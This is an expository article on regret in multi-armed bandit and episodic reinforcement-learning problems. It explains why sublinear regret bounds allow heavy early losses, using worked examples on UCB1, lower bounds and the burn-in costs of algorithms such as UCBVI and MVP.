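# Exploration costs and catastrophic early losses under sublinear regret

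## Regret and what a sublinear bound promises

In machine learning and statistics, regret is the standard measure of what an algorithm loses by having to learn. It is the total reward that the best fixed way of acting would have earned over a run, minus the total that the algorithm earned. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the length of the run, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Researchers often cite a proof of sublinear regret as evidence that an algorithm learns well. But the proof only limits total regret over long runs, so the algorithm can still perform very badly at the start.

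### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must repeatedly choose which one to play. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 because he wanted drug trials to adapt as results came in. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a simplified medical version. Patients arrive one at a time, and a doctor chooses one of several treatments for each and sees how well it works, on a scale from 0 to 1, before treating the next. The patients come independently from one fixed population, so each treatment's average effectiveness stays the same.

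Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and three treatments. Treatment A cures 60 percent of patients, B cures 55 percent and C cures 30 percent, but the doctor doesn't know these rates. Each treatment is an *arm*, and the number of arms is K = 3. Each patient is a round, and the number of rounds is the *horizon*, T = 1,000. A cure counts as a reward of 1 and a failure as 0. An arm's *gap* is the best arm's average reward minus its own, so B has a gap of 0.05 and C a gap of 0.30.

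A doctor who knew the cure rates would prescribe A throughout and expect 600 cures. A doctor who has to find out might give A to 860 patients, B to 100 and C to 40, for an expected 583 cures. The regret is 17 cures. The same figure comes out of the gaps: 100 × 0.05 plus 40 × 0.30. In general, writing Δₐ for the gap of arm a and Nₐ(T) for the number of times the learner has chosen it by round T, the expected regret is

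R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)]

where E stands for the average over all the chance involved. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the identity in two steps. The expected reward in a round depends only on the arm chosen in that round, so the expected loss in the round equals that arm's gap; grouping the rounds by arm then gives the sum. The formula contains counts and no dates. Forty prescriptions of C add 12 to the regret whether they go to the first forty patients or to every twenty-fifth one.

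Slivkins separates *realized* regret, which varies with luck from run to run, from *expected* regret, which averages over runs. In most theorems, "regret" without a qualifier means expected regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, also distinguish two benchmarks, the arm with the highest mean reward and the arm with the highest total reward on the actual draws. Chance alone moves the second benchmark by an amount of order √T, which would obscure the much smaller quantities that the theory can otherwise control. They therefore compare the learner with the arm that has the highest mean reward, and call the result pseudo-regret.

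### Why a learner has to try inferior arms

The problem is hard because the doctor sees the outcome of the prescribed treatment but learns nothing about what the others would have done. The only way to evaluate a treatment is to give it to someone. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can read the price changes of all the others in the evening, and so can evaluate a stock without owning it.

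Without deliberate trials, a doctor can abandon the best treatment permanently. Under a purely greedy rule, the doctor tries each treatment once and from then on prescribes whichever has the highest success rate so far. With probability 0.27, A fails on its single patient while at least one of B and C succeeds. A's success rate then stays at zero while a rival's stays above zero, so the doctor never returns to A. Each later patient has an expected loss of at least 0.05, and regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

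Exploring at a constant rate also leads to linear regret. A doctor who gives every hundredth patient a randomly chosen treatment will eventually identify A, but will keep losing a little over 0.001 cures per patient on average for as long as the trial lasts. Sublinear regret requires exploration that becomes less frequent over time without stopping too early.

One well-known method, UCB1, does this by adding a bonus, called the *confidence radius*, to each arm's observed average. After trying every arm once, it always chooses the arm with the highest sum. In Slivkins's version, the radius is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm. An arm with a poor average but few trials has a large radius, so it gets another trial. After many trials, the radius is small, and a poor average is enough to keep the arm from being chosen.

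### Two growth rates

Regret is sublinear when R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. The two most common rates in the theory are the natural logarithm of T, which is about 14 at a million rounds, and the square root of T, which is 1,000.

The logarithm comes from the confidence radius. With high probability, every arm's true average is within that arm's radius of its observed average. When this holds, UCB1 can choose an arm with gap Δ only while Δ is at most twice the arm's radius, which limits the arm to about 8 ln T / Δ² trials. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 8 ln T / Δ in total. Such bounds are called *problem-dependent* because they include a factor from the particular problem, here the gaps, which the user usually does not know in advance.

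That factor can be very large. With the three treatments and 1,000 patients, the expression allows a regret of about 184 for C and 1,105 for B. The largest possible regret is 300, which a doctor would incur by prescribing C to every patient, so the bound is true but uninformative at this horizon. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that, in general, the logarithmic bound becomes vacuous as a gap shrinks towards zero, although the arm's actual contribution can never exceed T times its gap.

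Slivkins combines those two limits to get the other rate, splitting the arms at a threshold gap ε. Arms with gaps below ε together add at most εT to the regret, since each round that uses one loses at most ε. Arms with larger gaps together add at most something of order K ln T / ε. The first quantity rises with ε and the second falls, and they balance when ε is √(K ln T / T). The total is then of order √(KT ln T), which doesn't depend on the gaps. This is a worst-case bound, valid for the hardest problem in the class, and UCB1 satisfies both it and the logarithmic bound.

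Neither rate can be improved much. For yes-or-no rewards such as cures, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reproduce a 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins. Under this theorem, any strategy that eventually does well on every such problem must, in the long run, choose each inferior arm at least ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that arm's rewards and those of the best arm. KL divergence measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from samples, so arms that resemble the best one need more trials.

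Garivier and colleagues restate the known result that, for any strategy, some problem with rewards between 0 and 1 forces a regret of at least one twentieth of √(KT), or of T if that is smaller. The problems behind this result have arms that yield a reward with probability 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, with ε tuned to T and K. This square-root rate is compatible with the logarithmic one because the hardest problem changes with the horizon. A good algorithm's regret on any fixed problem is eventually logarithmic, but the hardest problem's gap narrows as T grows, so at every horizon some problem has regret of order √T. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) presents a strategy that is optimal from both viewpoints.

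Algorithms that learn more slowly can also have sublinear regret. "Explore-first" tries every arm a set number of times and then commits to the one that performed best. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. With two arms and a million rounds, the setting in Slivkins's analysis requires roughly 24,000 trials of each arm before any result influences a choice. Slivkins calls the performance during this exploration phase "just *terrible*".

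### States, policies and episodes

In a bandit problem, a choice doesn't affect later options. In real treatment it often does, because a drug can change a patient's condition and therefore what will help at the next visit. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes this effect. At each step the learner is in some state, and its action brings a reward and moves it to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In the episodic version, the process restarts after H steps, the *episode length*, as when a new patient begins a course of H visits.

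Regret can also be defined for episodic problems. The loss in an episode is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner followed, and regret is the sum of these losses over episodes. Papers on episodic problems therefore often call regret sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) uses this definition for problems in which the learner must also respect a constraint, and points out that plain sums can hide losses there. A learner that breaks the constraint can outperform the best permitted policy, and its negative regret in some episodes can cancel positive regret in others. Constraint violations can cancel in the same way. Summing only the positive parts prevents this and gives a stronger guarantee.

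Regret is also measured against a comparison policy. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this policy may not be very good, in which case matching it is a modest achievement. The textbook also notes that many low-regret algorithms perform well in practice.

### Three runs with the same regret

The loss in a round is the best arm's average reward minus that of the arm chosen. Over a horizon of T = 1,000,000 rounds, very different sequences of losses can add up to a regret of 1,000, the square root of T.

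| Run | Losses | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.001 in every round | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Front-loaded | 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, then none | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Single blow | one loss of 1,000, in the last round | 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

These runs have the same final average, but they affect people very differently. If the rounds are patients, the steady run gives everyone a treatment very slightly worse than the best one. The front-loaded run gives a thousand patients in a row a treatment that never works while another always does. The single large loss cannot happen in the standard model, where rewards between 0 and 1 cap the loss in any round at 1. It requires losses outside that range, which are possible in many real decisions.

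A learner with sublinear regret can't keep losing 0.001 per round forever, because its regret would then be linear, but it could still be losing at that rate at round one million. A bound that holds at every round t, instead of only at the end, also restricts the order of losses to some extent. A bound of √t at every round forbids the front-loaded run, but a bound of 32√t, which has the same growth rate, permits it.

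*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), a paper on episodic learning, observes that a regret guarantee limits only the accumulated loss and so cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. The paper adds that an algorithm with optimal regret may still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. A simple schedule shows how this can happen with sublinear regret. Suppose a learner chooses an arm with gap 1 in every round whose number is a perfect square, and the best arm in all other rounds. It chooses the worse arm 1,000 times in the first million rounds and keeps choosing it forever, but its regret after t rounds never exceeds √t.

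That paper proposes a remedy called Uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct"), which limits the number of episodes in which the learner's policy falls short by more than a given amount. With high probability, the limit holds for all amounts simultaneously. This excludes the perfect-squares learner and also implies low regret, but it doesn't restrict when the bad episodes occur. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that an algorithm with the Uniform-PAC property could play a significantly bad policy at some very late round. Slivkins, writing about bandits, likewise mentions that one may want a decreasing bound on the loss in each round, to avoid spikes.

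Judging whether a learner behaves acceptably during learning requires more than the growth rate of its regret bound. The length of the early phase matters, since regret grows almost linearly at first, as Garivier and colleagues prove. So do the horizon at which the user evaluates the bound and the constants that the growth rate leaves out, such as the gaps and the number of arms or states. If the bound is on expected regret, the user also needs to know how far a single unlucky run can stray from the average. The user must also know how large the worst single loss can be and whether any later reward can make up for it.

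## Why the first rounds of a bandit problem are costly

Until a learner has seen enough results, it can do little better than choose at random, so its regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Garivier and colleagues call this a "folk result", one that researchers believed without a general proof. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had shown that for every strategy, there is a difficult problem on which regret grows linearly at first and logarithmically later. Garivier and colleagues proved early linear growth for bandit problems in general, for strategies that meet some mild conditions.

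### Three phases of regret

Garivier and colleagues divide a run into three phases. In the *initial linear phase*, the learner plays all the arms about equally often. In the transition phase, it has enough observations to notice differences between them. In the final phase, it is nearly certain which arm is best, and further trials of the others only confirm this. Regret grows logarithmically only in this last phase, which Garivier and colleagues say runs may often not reach in applications, especially when there are many arms.

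While the learner plays all arms equally, its average loss per round is the average of the gaps. The doctor with three treatments, whose gaps are 0, 0.05 and 0.30, would lose about 0.12 cures per patient during this phase. If the trial ended there, the total loss would have grown in proportion to the number of patients, rather than at the logarithmic rate in the regret bound.

### How many early trials an inferior arm must receive

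How many trials an inferior arm needs depends on how closely its rewards resemble those of an arm that really would be best. Garivier and colleagues measure this with a quantity called K_inf. Write νₐ for the reward distribution of arm a, and μ* for the average reward of the best arm. Then

K_inf(a) = the smallest KL divergence from νₐ to any possible distribution with an average above μ*

Strictly, K_inf is an infimum, because a smallest value may not exist. "Possible" distributions are those allowed by the learner's starting assumptions. If those assumptions exclude every distribution with an average above μ*, K_inf is infinite and the theorem requires no trials of the arm.

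The theorem applies to any strategy that is at least as good as uniform play, in the sense that on every problem it plays each best arm at least T/K times on average. Such a strategy must play every arm a at least

(T/K) · (1 − √(2T · K_inf(a)))

times on average. As long as T is at most 1/(8 K_inf(a)), the square root is at most one half, so arm a receives at least T/(2K) plays. That is half of what it would get if the learner chose at random.

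The proof starts by constructing a second problem, identical to the first except that the average reward of one inferior arm, a, is raised slightly above μ*. Arm a is the best arm in this second problem, so the strategy must play it at least T/K times on average. The learner isn't told which problem it faces.

The next step limits how much the learner can find out. Each play of arm a provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the KL divergence between the original and the altered distribution. Plays of the other arms provide none, because those arms are identical in both problems. The learner's choices depend only on what it has observed (and on random numbers that carry no information), so its behaviour can't differ between the two problems by more than the evidence permits. If x is the expected fraction of rounds it spends on arm a in the original problem and y the fraction in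 the altered one, then

E[Nₐ(T)] · KL ≥ kl(x, y),

where kl(x, y) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities x and y. Garivier and colleagues call the general form of this statement the fundamental inequality. Other researchers have since used it widely, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives finite-horizon regret bounds from it.

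If x is at least 1/K, the bound already holds. Otherwise x < 1/K ≤ y, so kl(x, y) is at least (K/2)(1/K − x)². The left side of the inequality is at most (T/K) · KL, because the learner played the arm fewer than T/K times on average. Solving for x gives x ≥ (1/K)(1 − √(2T · KL)). Choosing the altered arm to be as hard to detect as possible replaces KL by K_inf.

A learner that neglected arm a from the start would also neglect it in the problem where a is best, because the learner can tell the two problems apart only by playing arm a.

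The theorem has to restrict which strategies it covers, because a rule that always plays arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best. Garivier and colleagues report that every well-performing strategy they could think of meets their conditions, including UCB1 and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm, given the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. The theorem does not cover a doctor who gives the first hundred patients an established drug, because when one of the new drugs is better, that doctor chooses the best arm less often than random choice would.

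### More arms, longer phases

The length of the phase in this theorem doesn't depend on the number of arms, although one would expect it to, since with ten arms each gets only about a tenth of the observations. Garivier and colleagues therefore prove a version that compares an inferior arm a with a best arm a*. It requires the strategy to treat two best arms alike if their reward distributions are identical. For any T up to K/(32 KL(νₐ, νₐ*)), the learner plays a at least T/K times on average, or the ratio of its plays of a to its plays of a* averages at least one half, or both. (An unplayed arm counts as having one play.) The proof again changes one arm, this time turning a into a copy of a*, so that the learner has no reason to prefer either. The bound on the average ratio is weak, though, because a few runs in which the learner hardly plays a* can raise that average a lot.

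A further theorem gives a lower bound on the total number of plays of all inferior arms. It also requires that making the inferior arms worse does not make the learner play the best arms less. When there is a single best arm, the inferior arms together receive at least half as many plays as they would under random choice, for any T up to K divided by eight times the KL divergence between the worst arm and the best.

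In one example, ten arms have normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and the best arm's mean is 0.1 higher than that of the other nine. The KL divergence between the best arm's distribution and any other arm's is half the squared gap, or 0.005, and K_inf has the same value.

| Guaranteed behaviour | Holds up to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each inferior arm gets at least half of an equal share | 1/(8 K_inf) | 25 rounds |
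| Each inferior arm gets an equal share, or averages at least half as many plays as the best arm | K/(32 KL) | 62.5 rounds |
| All inferior arms together get at least half their share under random choice | K/(8 KL) | 250 rounds |

In the first 250 rounds, the learner must play inferior arms at least 112.5 times on average, so it loses at least 11.25 out of a possible 25.

These figures are lower limits on the length of the phase, not estimates of it. After 62 rounds of equal play, each arm has had about six trials, and an average over six such rewards is typically off by 0.4, four times the gap. Reducing the typical error in the difference between two arms to 0.1 would take 200 trials of each arm, or 2,000 rounds. In practice, the learner may be choosing nearly at random for much longer than the proven limits.

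Garivier and colleagues reached a similar view from simulations of Thompson sampling on problems with yes-or-no rewards. With two arms that succeed 50 and 49 percent of the time, their first theorem covers about 625 rounds. With seven arms that succeed between 4.3 and 5 percent of the time, it covers about 231 rounds, and their theorem about all inferior arms together covers about 1,619. In both problems, the average number of plays of the worst arm stayed between T/(2K) and T/K in the early rounds, as the theory requires. They add that this early phase is "probably longer than what was quantified".

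### The lower bound of Lai and Robbins

In another simulation, Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on six arms with success rates of 5, 4, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 percent, averaging over 500 runs. The early part of the regret curve looked linear rather than logarithmic. More surprisingly, the regret stayed far below the Lai and Robbins lower bound unless the run was extremely long.

This isn't a contradiction, because the bound describes only what happens in the limit. It covers strategies that are *uniformly fast convergent*, which means that on every problem the expected plays of each inferior arm grow more slowly than any positive power of T. Garivier and colleagues prove it with K_inf in place of the KL divergence to the best arm. Multiplying the required plays by the gaps and adding up the arms gives a long-run regret of at least about

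ln T · Σₐ Δₐ / K_inf(a).

For the six arms, the sum is about 16.3, and more than half of it comes from the 4 percent arm, which is the hardest to tell from the best. At 1,000 rounds the expression equals 112, but a learner that played the worst arm every round would have a regret of only 45. The expression stays above the largest possible regret until about round 2,900, so it can't be a lower bound on regret before then.

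Researchers have also proved versions for a fixed number of rounds. Garivier and colleagues show that the required number of plays is ln T / K_inf minus a correction of order ln(ln T). A different version, which *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) reproduces, shows when the logarithm begins to apply. It compares the learner's regret on two problems that differ in one arm, which is inferior in the first and best in the second. Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, and the arm is 0.1 below the best arm in the first problem and 0.1 above all the others in the second. The bound then requires no plays of that arm until the learner's two regrets add up to less than T/40, so it does not constrain a learner that is still losing heavily.

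### What UCB1 guarantees

Lower bounds describe the losses that no reasonable learner can avoid. A user choosing an algorithm will also want an upper bound on its losses. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002), which introduced UCB1, gives the standard example. In the original version of UCB1, the confidence radius depends on t, the number of rounds so far, instead of T, the total number of rounds, so the algorithm doesn't need to know how long the run will be.

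If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret of UCB1 after any number of rounds T is at most

8 ln T · Σ 1/Δₐ + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δₐ,

with both sums over the inferior arms. The first term comes from the familiar limit of 8 ln T / Δₐ² plays per inferior arm, which holds as long as every true average lies within its arm's radius. The second term allows for misleading averages. Their probability falls so quickly with t that over an entire run they account for no more than π²/3 extra plays of each arm. The remaining 1 comes from rounding up.

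Auer and colleagues point out that the factor 8/Δₐ² is larger than the theory requires. The KL divergence is always at least 2Δₐ², so the factor in the Lai–Robbins bound is at most 1/(2Δₐ²), which is sixteen times smaller. UCB2, a more complicated algorithm in the same paper, has a factor that can be brought arbitrarily close to 1/(2Δₐ²). But as the factor approaches that value, another constant in the bound, which doesn't grow with T, goes to infinity, so the bound improves for long runs and gets weaker for short ones.

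The hardest problem in their experiments has one arm that succeeds 55 percent of the time and nine that succeed 45 percent of the time. All nine gaps are 0.1, so the UCB1 bound is 720 ln T plus about 4. The largest possible regret is 0.1 · T, which a learner incurs by never playing the best arm. The bound exceeds this maximum, and is therefore uninformative, until about 81,000 rounds. If the nine gaps are 0.01 instead, the bound is about 7,200 ln T and the largest possible regret is 0.01 · T, so the bound is uninformative until about 11.7 million rounds.

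### An uninformative bound is not evidence of bad behaviour

Those figures come from an upper bound on UCB1's losses, and its actual losses may be far smaller. They therefore don't show that UCB1 performs terribly for 81,000 rounds.

We can roughly estimate how often UCB1 plays each arm in the problem with one arm at 0.55 and nine at 0.45 by assuming that every observed average equals the true one. UCB1 plays the arm with the largest sum of average and radius, and playing an arm shrinks its radius. The sums therefore stay close to each other, which determines how many times UCB1 plays each arm under this assumption. In real runs, the counts vary around these estimates by chance.

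| Rounds | Largest possible regret | Regret from choosing at random | UCB1, rough calculation | UCB1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 83 | 4,977 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 590 | 6,635 |
| 81,000 | 8,100 | 7,290 | 1,450 | 8,141 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 2,240 | 9,951 |

UCB1 does hardly better than choosing at random for the first thousand rounds. By round 81,000 it plays the best arm more than nine times out of ten. The bound is equally uninformative at both points, and even a learner that always chose at random would satisfy it for about 91,000 rounds. A user who needs to know how UCB1 behaves in the first 81,000 rounds has to rely on simulation, experience or a sharper theorem.

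An algorithm's proven regret bounds are only loosely connected to its performance. Auer and colleagues tested UCB1-tuned, a variant of UCB1 that takes the variance of each arm's rewards into account. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their tests, but they could not prove any regret bound for it.

Their paper also contains the opposite case, a strong guarantee for an algorithm that performs poorly early on by design. The algorithm, εₙ-greedy, plays a random arm with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise plays the arm with the best average so far. After a purely random opening, their theorem limits the probability of choosing an inferior arm at each individual round, which UCB1's bound does not do. But the user must know a number d no larger than the smallest gap and choose a constant c, which must be above about 5 for that probability to fall in proportion to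 1/n. The random opening lasts until round cK/d². With K = 10 arms, that takes more than 5,000 rounds if d = 0.1 and more than 500,000 if d = 0.01. They searched for better values of c in experiments but found none that worked reasonably well on every problem. When c was too small, regret grew linearly.

An algorithm can be optimal in theory and still have much higher regret than ordinary UCB on a particular problem. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) recounts an example by Lattimore involving MOSS, which achieves the best possible long-run and worst-case rates. Lattimore's problem has K arms with Gaussian rewards and lasts K³ rounds. One inferior arm has a gap of 1/K, and the other inferior arms have gaps of 1. MOSS has regret of order K², while UCB has regret of at most order K ln K. With 100 arms and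 a million rounds, this is 10,000 against about 460, ignoring constant factors. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) likewise object in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that much of the theory judges algorithms as T goes to infinity, while in a run of fixed length the exploration itself is a significant cost.

### Why small gaps do limited damage

Near-ties take the longest to learn, but each mistake adds little regret, so they are not the most dangerous problems even though the bound for UCB1 gets worse as the gaps shrink. Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, and each trial of the inferior arm adds Δ to the expected regret, so the total is of order 1/Δ. When Δ is very small, the regret is limited further because it cannot exceed T · Δ over T rounds.

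Garivier and colleagues prove a bound for two Gaussian arms with variance 1 that captures both effects. It applies to any strategy that plays two identical arms equally often, even one that knows the best arm's average in advance. The steps of their proof give a regret of at least

Δ / (Δ² + 4/T).

(The printed theorem has 1/T where the proof yields 4/T. The printed version can't be right because, at a gap of zero, it would require T plays of an arm that gets only T/2.) For a run of 10,000 rounds, the formula gives these minimum values.

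| Gap | Average plays of the inferior arm, at least | Regret, at least | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,494 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 25 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 9.6 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The minimum regret is highest at a gap of 0.02, or 2/√T in general. At that gap, a mistake is large enough to matter but small enough for the learner to miss for much of the run. With a gap of 0.001, the learner may never find out which arm is better, but it loses at most 10 over the run. With a gap of 1, one or two trials can be enough to identify the better arm.

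The harm done by an initial linear phase therefore depends on what the gap measures. A doctor comparing two drugs that cure 55 and 56 percent of patients may need thousands of patients to find out which is better, but on average only one fewer patient is cured for every hundred who receive the worse drug. This calculation treats all losses as interchangeable amounts of average reward, so a small gap means that mistakes do little harm only if the reward includes everything the user cares about.

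### The worst problem for a given run

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) proves the worst-case lower bound already quoted, that any algorithm can be forced to lose at least (1/20) · min(√(KT), T) for any K ≥ 2 and any T. The bound is called *distribution-free* because it doesn't depend on the gaps, so a user who doesn't know them can still apply it. Later work raised the constant from 1/20 to 1/8.

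Garivier and colleagues derive a lower bound on the learner's loss from the fundamental inequality. They start with K arms that all succeed half the time. Over T rounds, at least one arm is played no more than T/K times on average. They raise that arm's success rate to 1/2 + ε, where ε is √(K/T)/4. With so few plays of the improved arm, the learner sees too little evidence of the change to move most of its plays there. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, ε is 0.025 and the learner loses at least 5 successes on average, out of a possible 25. For any longer run, the learner still loses at least a fifth of the maximum on the problem constructed for that length.

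The unavoidable loss also depends on noise. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ and averages between −M and M, *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of √(KT) times the smaller of σ/8 and M/4. Noisier rewards make the best arm harder to identify, so the bound rises with σ until the limited range of the averages caps it.

When T is smaller than K, the minimum in the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is T, so the learner's regret on the hardest problem is at least T/20. This regret is linear in T, as one would expect when the run ends before the learner has tried every arm.

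Worst-case bounds don't depend on the gaps, so they can become informative sooner than logarithmic ones. The paper by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire also introduces Exp3, an algorithm that requires no assumptions about how the rewards arise. If the user tunes it for a known T, its expected regret is at most 2.63 · √(KT ln K). For ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.1, this bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 16,000 rounds, compared with 81,000 for UCB1's logarithmic bound. With gaps of 0.01, it takes about 1.6 million rounds instead of 11.7 million. The logarithmic bound grows more slowly, however, and is much lower in sufficiently long runs.

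## Start-up costs in reinforcement learning

A learner in a bandit problem can try any arm at any time, but a learner in an MDP must reach a state before it can try an action there, and that action may lead to many different next states. Heavy early losses can therefore last much longer than the initial linear phase of a bandit problem, and regret bounds for MDPs usually contain extra terms for the start of the run.

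### Leading and lower-order terms

UCBVI, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first algorithm with a proven regret that eventually grows at the best possible rate in episodic MDPs. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give its bound, which holds with high probability, as

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³,

leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the episode length and K the number of episodes. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, so the learner can lose at most H per episode. This version covers *nonstationary* MDPs, in which the transition probabilities can differ from one step of the episode to the next. Azar and colleagues assumed the same probabilities at every step, so their own bound depends on H differently.

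The first part of the sum is the *leading term*, which determines how fast the bound grows in the long run. The second is a *lower-order term*, which doesn't grow with K but can be far larger than the leading term at first. The two are equal when K is S³AH³. That number of episodes is UCBVI's *burn-in cost*, the experience it needs before its proven regret matches the best possible rate.

With 100 states, 10 actions and episodes of 50 steps, the lower-order term is 12.5 billion and the burn-in cost is 1.25 trillion episodes.

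### Where UCBVI's two terms come from

UCBVI extends the idea behind UCB1 to problems with states. For every combination of state, action and step, it records how often the learner has been there and which states came next. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, it estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus a bonus like UCB1's. Estimates start at H and can't exceed it, so an untried action has the highest possible estimate. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

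With high probability, none of these estimates is too low. The loss in an episode is then at most the amount by which UCBVI overestimated the value of its own policy, and in the long run most of that comes from the bonuses. Each bonus is roughly √(v/n), where n is the number of earlier tries and v is the variance of the next state's value. The values of 1/n add up to about log K for each of the SAH combinations, or SAH log K in total. The variances add up to at most H² per episode on average, or KH² over the run. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses therefore total at most about √(SAH · KH²), which is the leading term.

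The lower-order term comes from a difficulty in the proof. UCBVI computes its transition probabilities and value estimates from the same past episodes, so their errors can be correlated, and the usual inequalities for independent samples don't apply. The standard proof replaces the estimated values with the true optimal values, which are fixed, and bounds the difference separately. The difference can be large early in a run but is small later, and bounding it introduces an extra factor of S.

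Chen and colleagues point out that there are no lower bounds for UCBVI specifically, so its large burn-in cost may only reflect how researchers have analysed it.

### Burn-in costs compared

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the burn-in costs of the algorithms that eventually reach the optimal rate. The table applies some of the paper's formulas to the example with S = 100, A = 10 and H = 50. The last column gives the point at which the whole bound falls below HK, the largest possible regret. All the figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison.

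| Algorithm | Lower-order term | Burn-in cost | Burn-in in the example (episodes) | Bound uninformative until about (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S²AH³ | S³AH³ | 1.25 trillion | 250 million |
| UCB-Adv (2020) | S²A^(3/2)H^(33/4)K^(1/4) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 7 × 10⁶¹ | 6 × 10²³ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁴ | SAH⁵ | 312.5 billion | 130 million |
| MVP, 2021 analysis | S²AH² | S³AH | 500 million | 5.5 million |
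| MVP, modified (2023) | none | none | none | 50,000 |

UCBMQ's burn-in cost rises steeply with the episode length, while that of the 2021 MVP analysis rises steeply with the number of states, so which is lower depends on the problem. For episodes of 50 steps, UCBMQ's burn-in cost is lower once there are more than 2,500 states.

A learner can perform well long before its burn-in ends. In the example, UCBVI's bound becomes informative after about 250 million episodes, and by the end of the burn-in it limits the average loss to 0.02 per episode, out of a possible 50. The bound takes much longer to reach the optimal rate because that rate allows very little loss per episode by then.

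### How Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in cost

Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) is closely related to UCBVI but updates its model much less often. It re-estimates the transition probabilities for a combination of state, action and step only when the number of visits to that combination reaches a power of two, so each estimate changes only about twenty times in a million episodes. The 2021 version also followed this rule, but it computed each new estimate from all the visits so far. Zhang and colleagues changed the estimate to use only the visits since the previous update, which helped them prove a sharper bound.

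Infrequent updates make the dependence between the estimates manageable. If the complete update schedule were fixed in advance, the transition estimates for step h would depend only on samples from step h, and the value estimates for step h + 1 only on samples from later steps. The two would then be independent, and the standard inequalities would apply.

In reality the timetable depends on the data, so the proof has to cover every possible timetable. Zhang and colleagues call each one a "profile". Making an inequality hold for N profiles at once adds a quantity of order ln N to the bound. If the model changed after every episode, N would grow exponentially with K and the bound would be too weak to use. With the doubling rule, N is at most (4SAHK)^(SAH log₂K + 1), so ln N grows only in proportion to SAH, apart from logarithmic factors. This is small enough to leave the leading term unchanged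 and remove the larger term.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting regret is at most the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK. No algorithm can do better on the hardest problems, whatever the number of episodes.

### What a bound without burn-in still permits

The modified MVP can still perform very badly at the start. For the first SAH episodes, the smaller of the two quantities is HK, which is the most that any learner could lose. In the example, this period lasts 50,000 episodes, or 2.5 million steps. A learner that earned nothing throughout it would satisfy the guarantee, even if the best policy earned the full reward. The matching lower bound shows that on the hardest problems every algorithm must lose some constant fraction of HK in this period.

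Performance then improves gradually. The bound divided by K is √(SAH³/K), which falls to 5 per episode, a tenth of the maximum, after 5 million episodes and to a hundredth of the maximum after 500 million.

The omitted factors make the real guarantee much weaker. In the proof, the bound stays at HK until K exceeds B · SAH, where

B = 4000 (log₂K)³ · ln(3SAH) · ln(200SAH²K²/δ)

and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 0.01, the example needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes to get past this point. The burn-in figures in the table leave out such factors for every algorithm, so this doesn't make MVP worse than the others. It does mean that a user can't read "no burn-in" as a promise about the first million episodes.

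Zhang and colleagues also prove tighter regret bounds for easier problems. In one of these, the leading term shrinks as the environment becomes less random, but there is also a lower-order term of SAH², and they show that such a term is unavoidable. In the example, this term is 2.5 million, equivalent to losing all the reward from 50,000 episodes.

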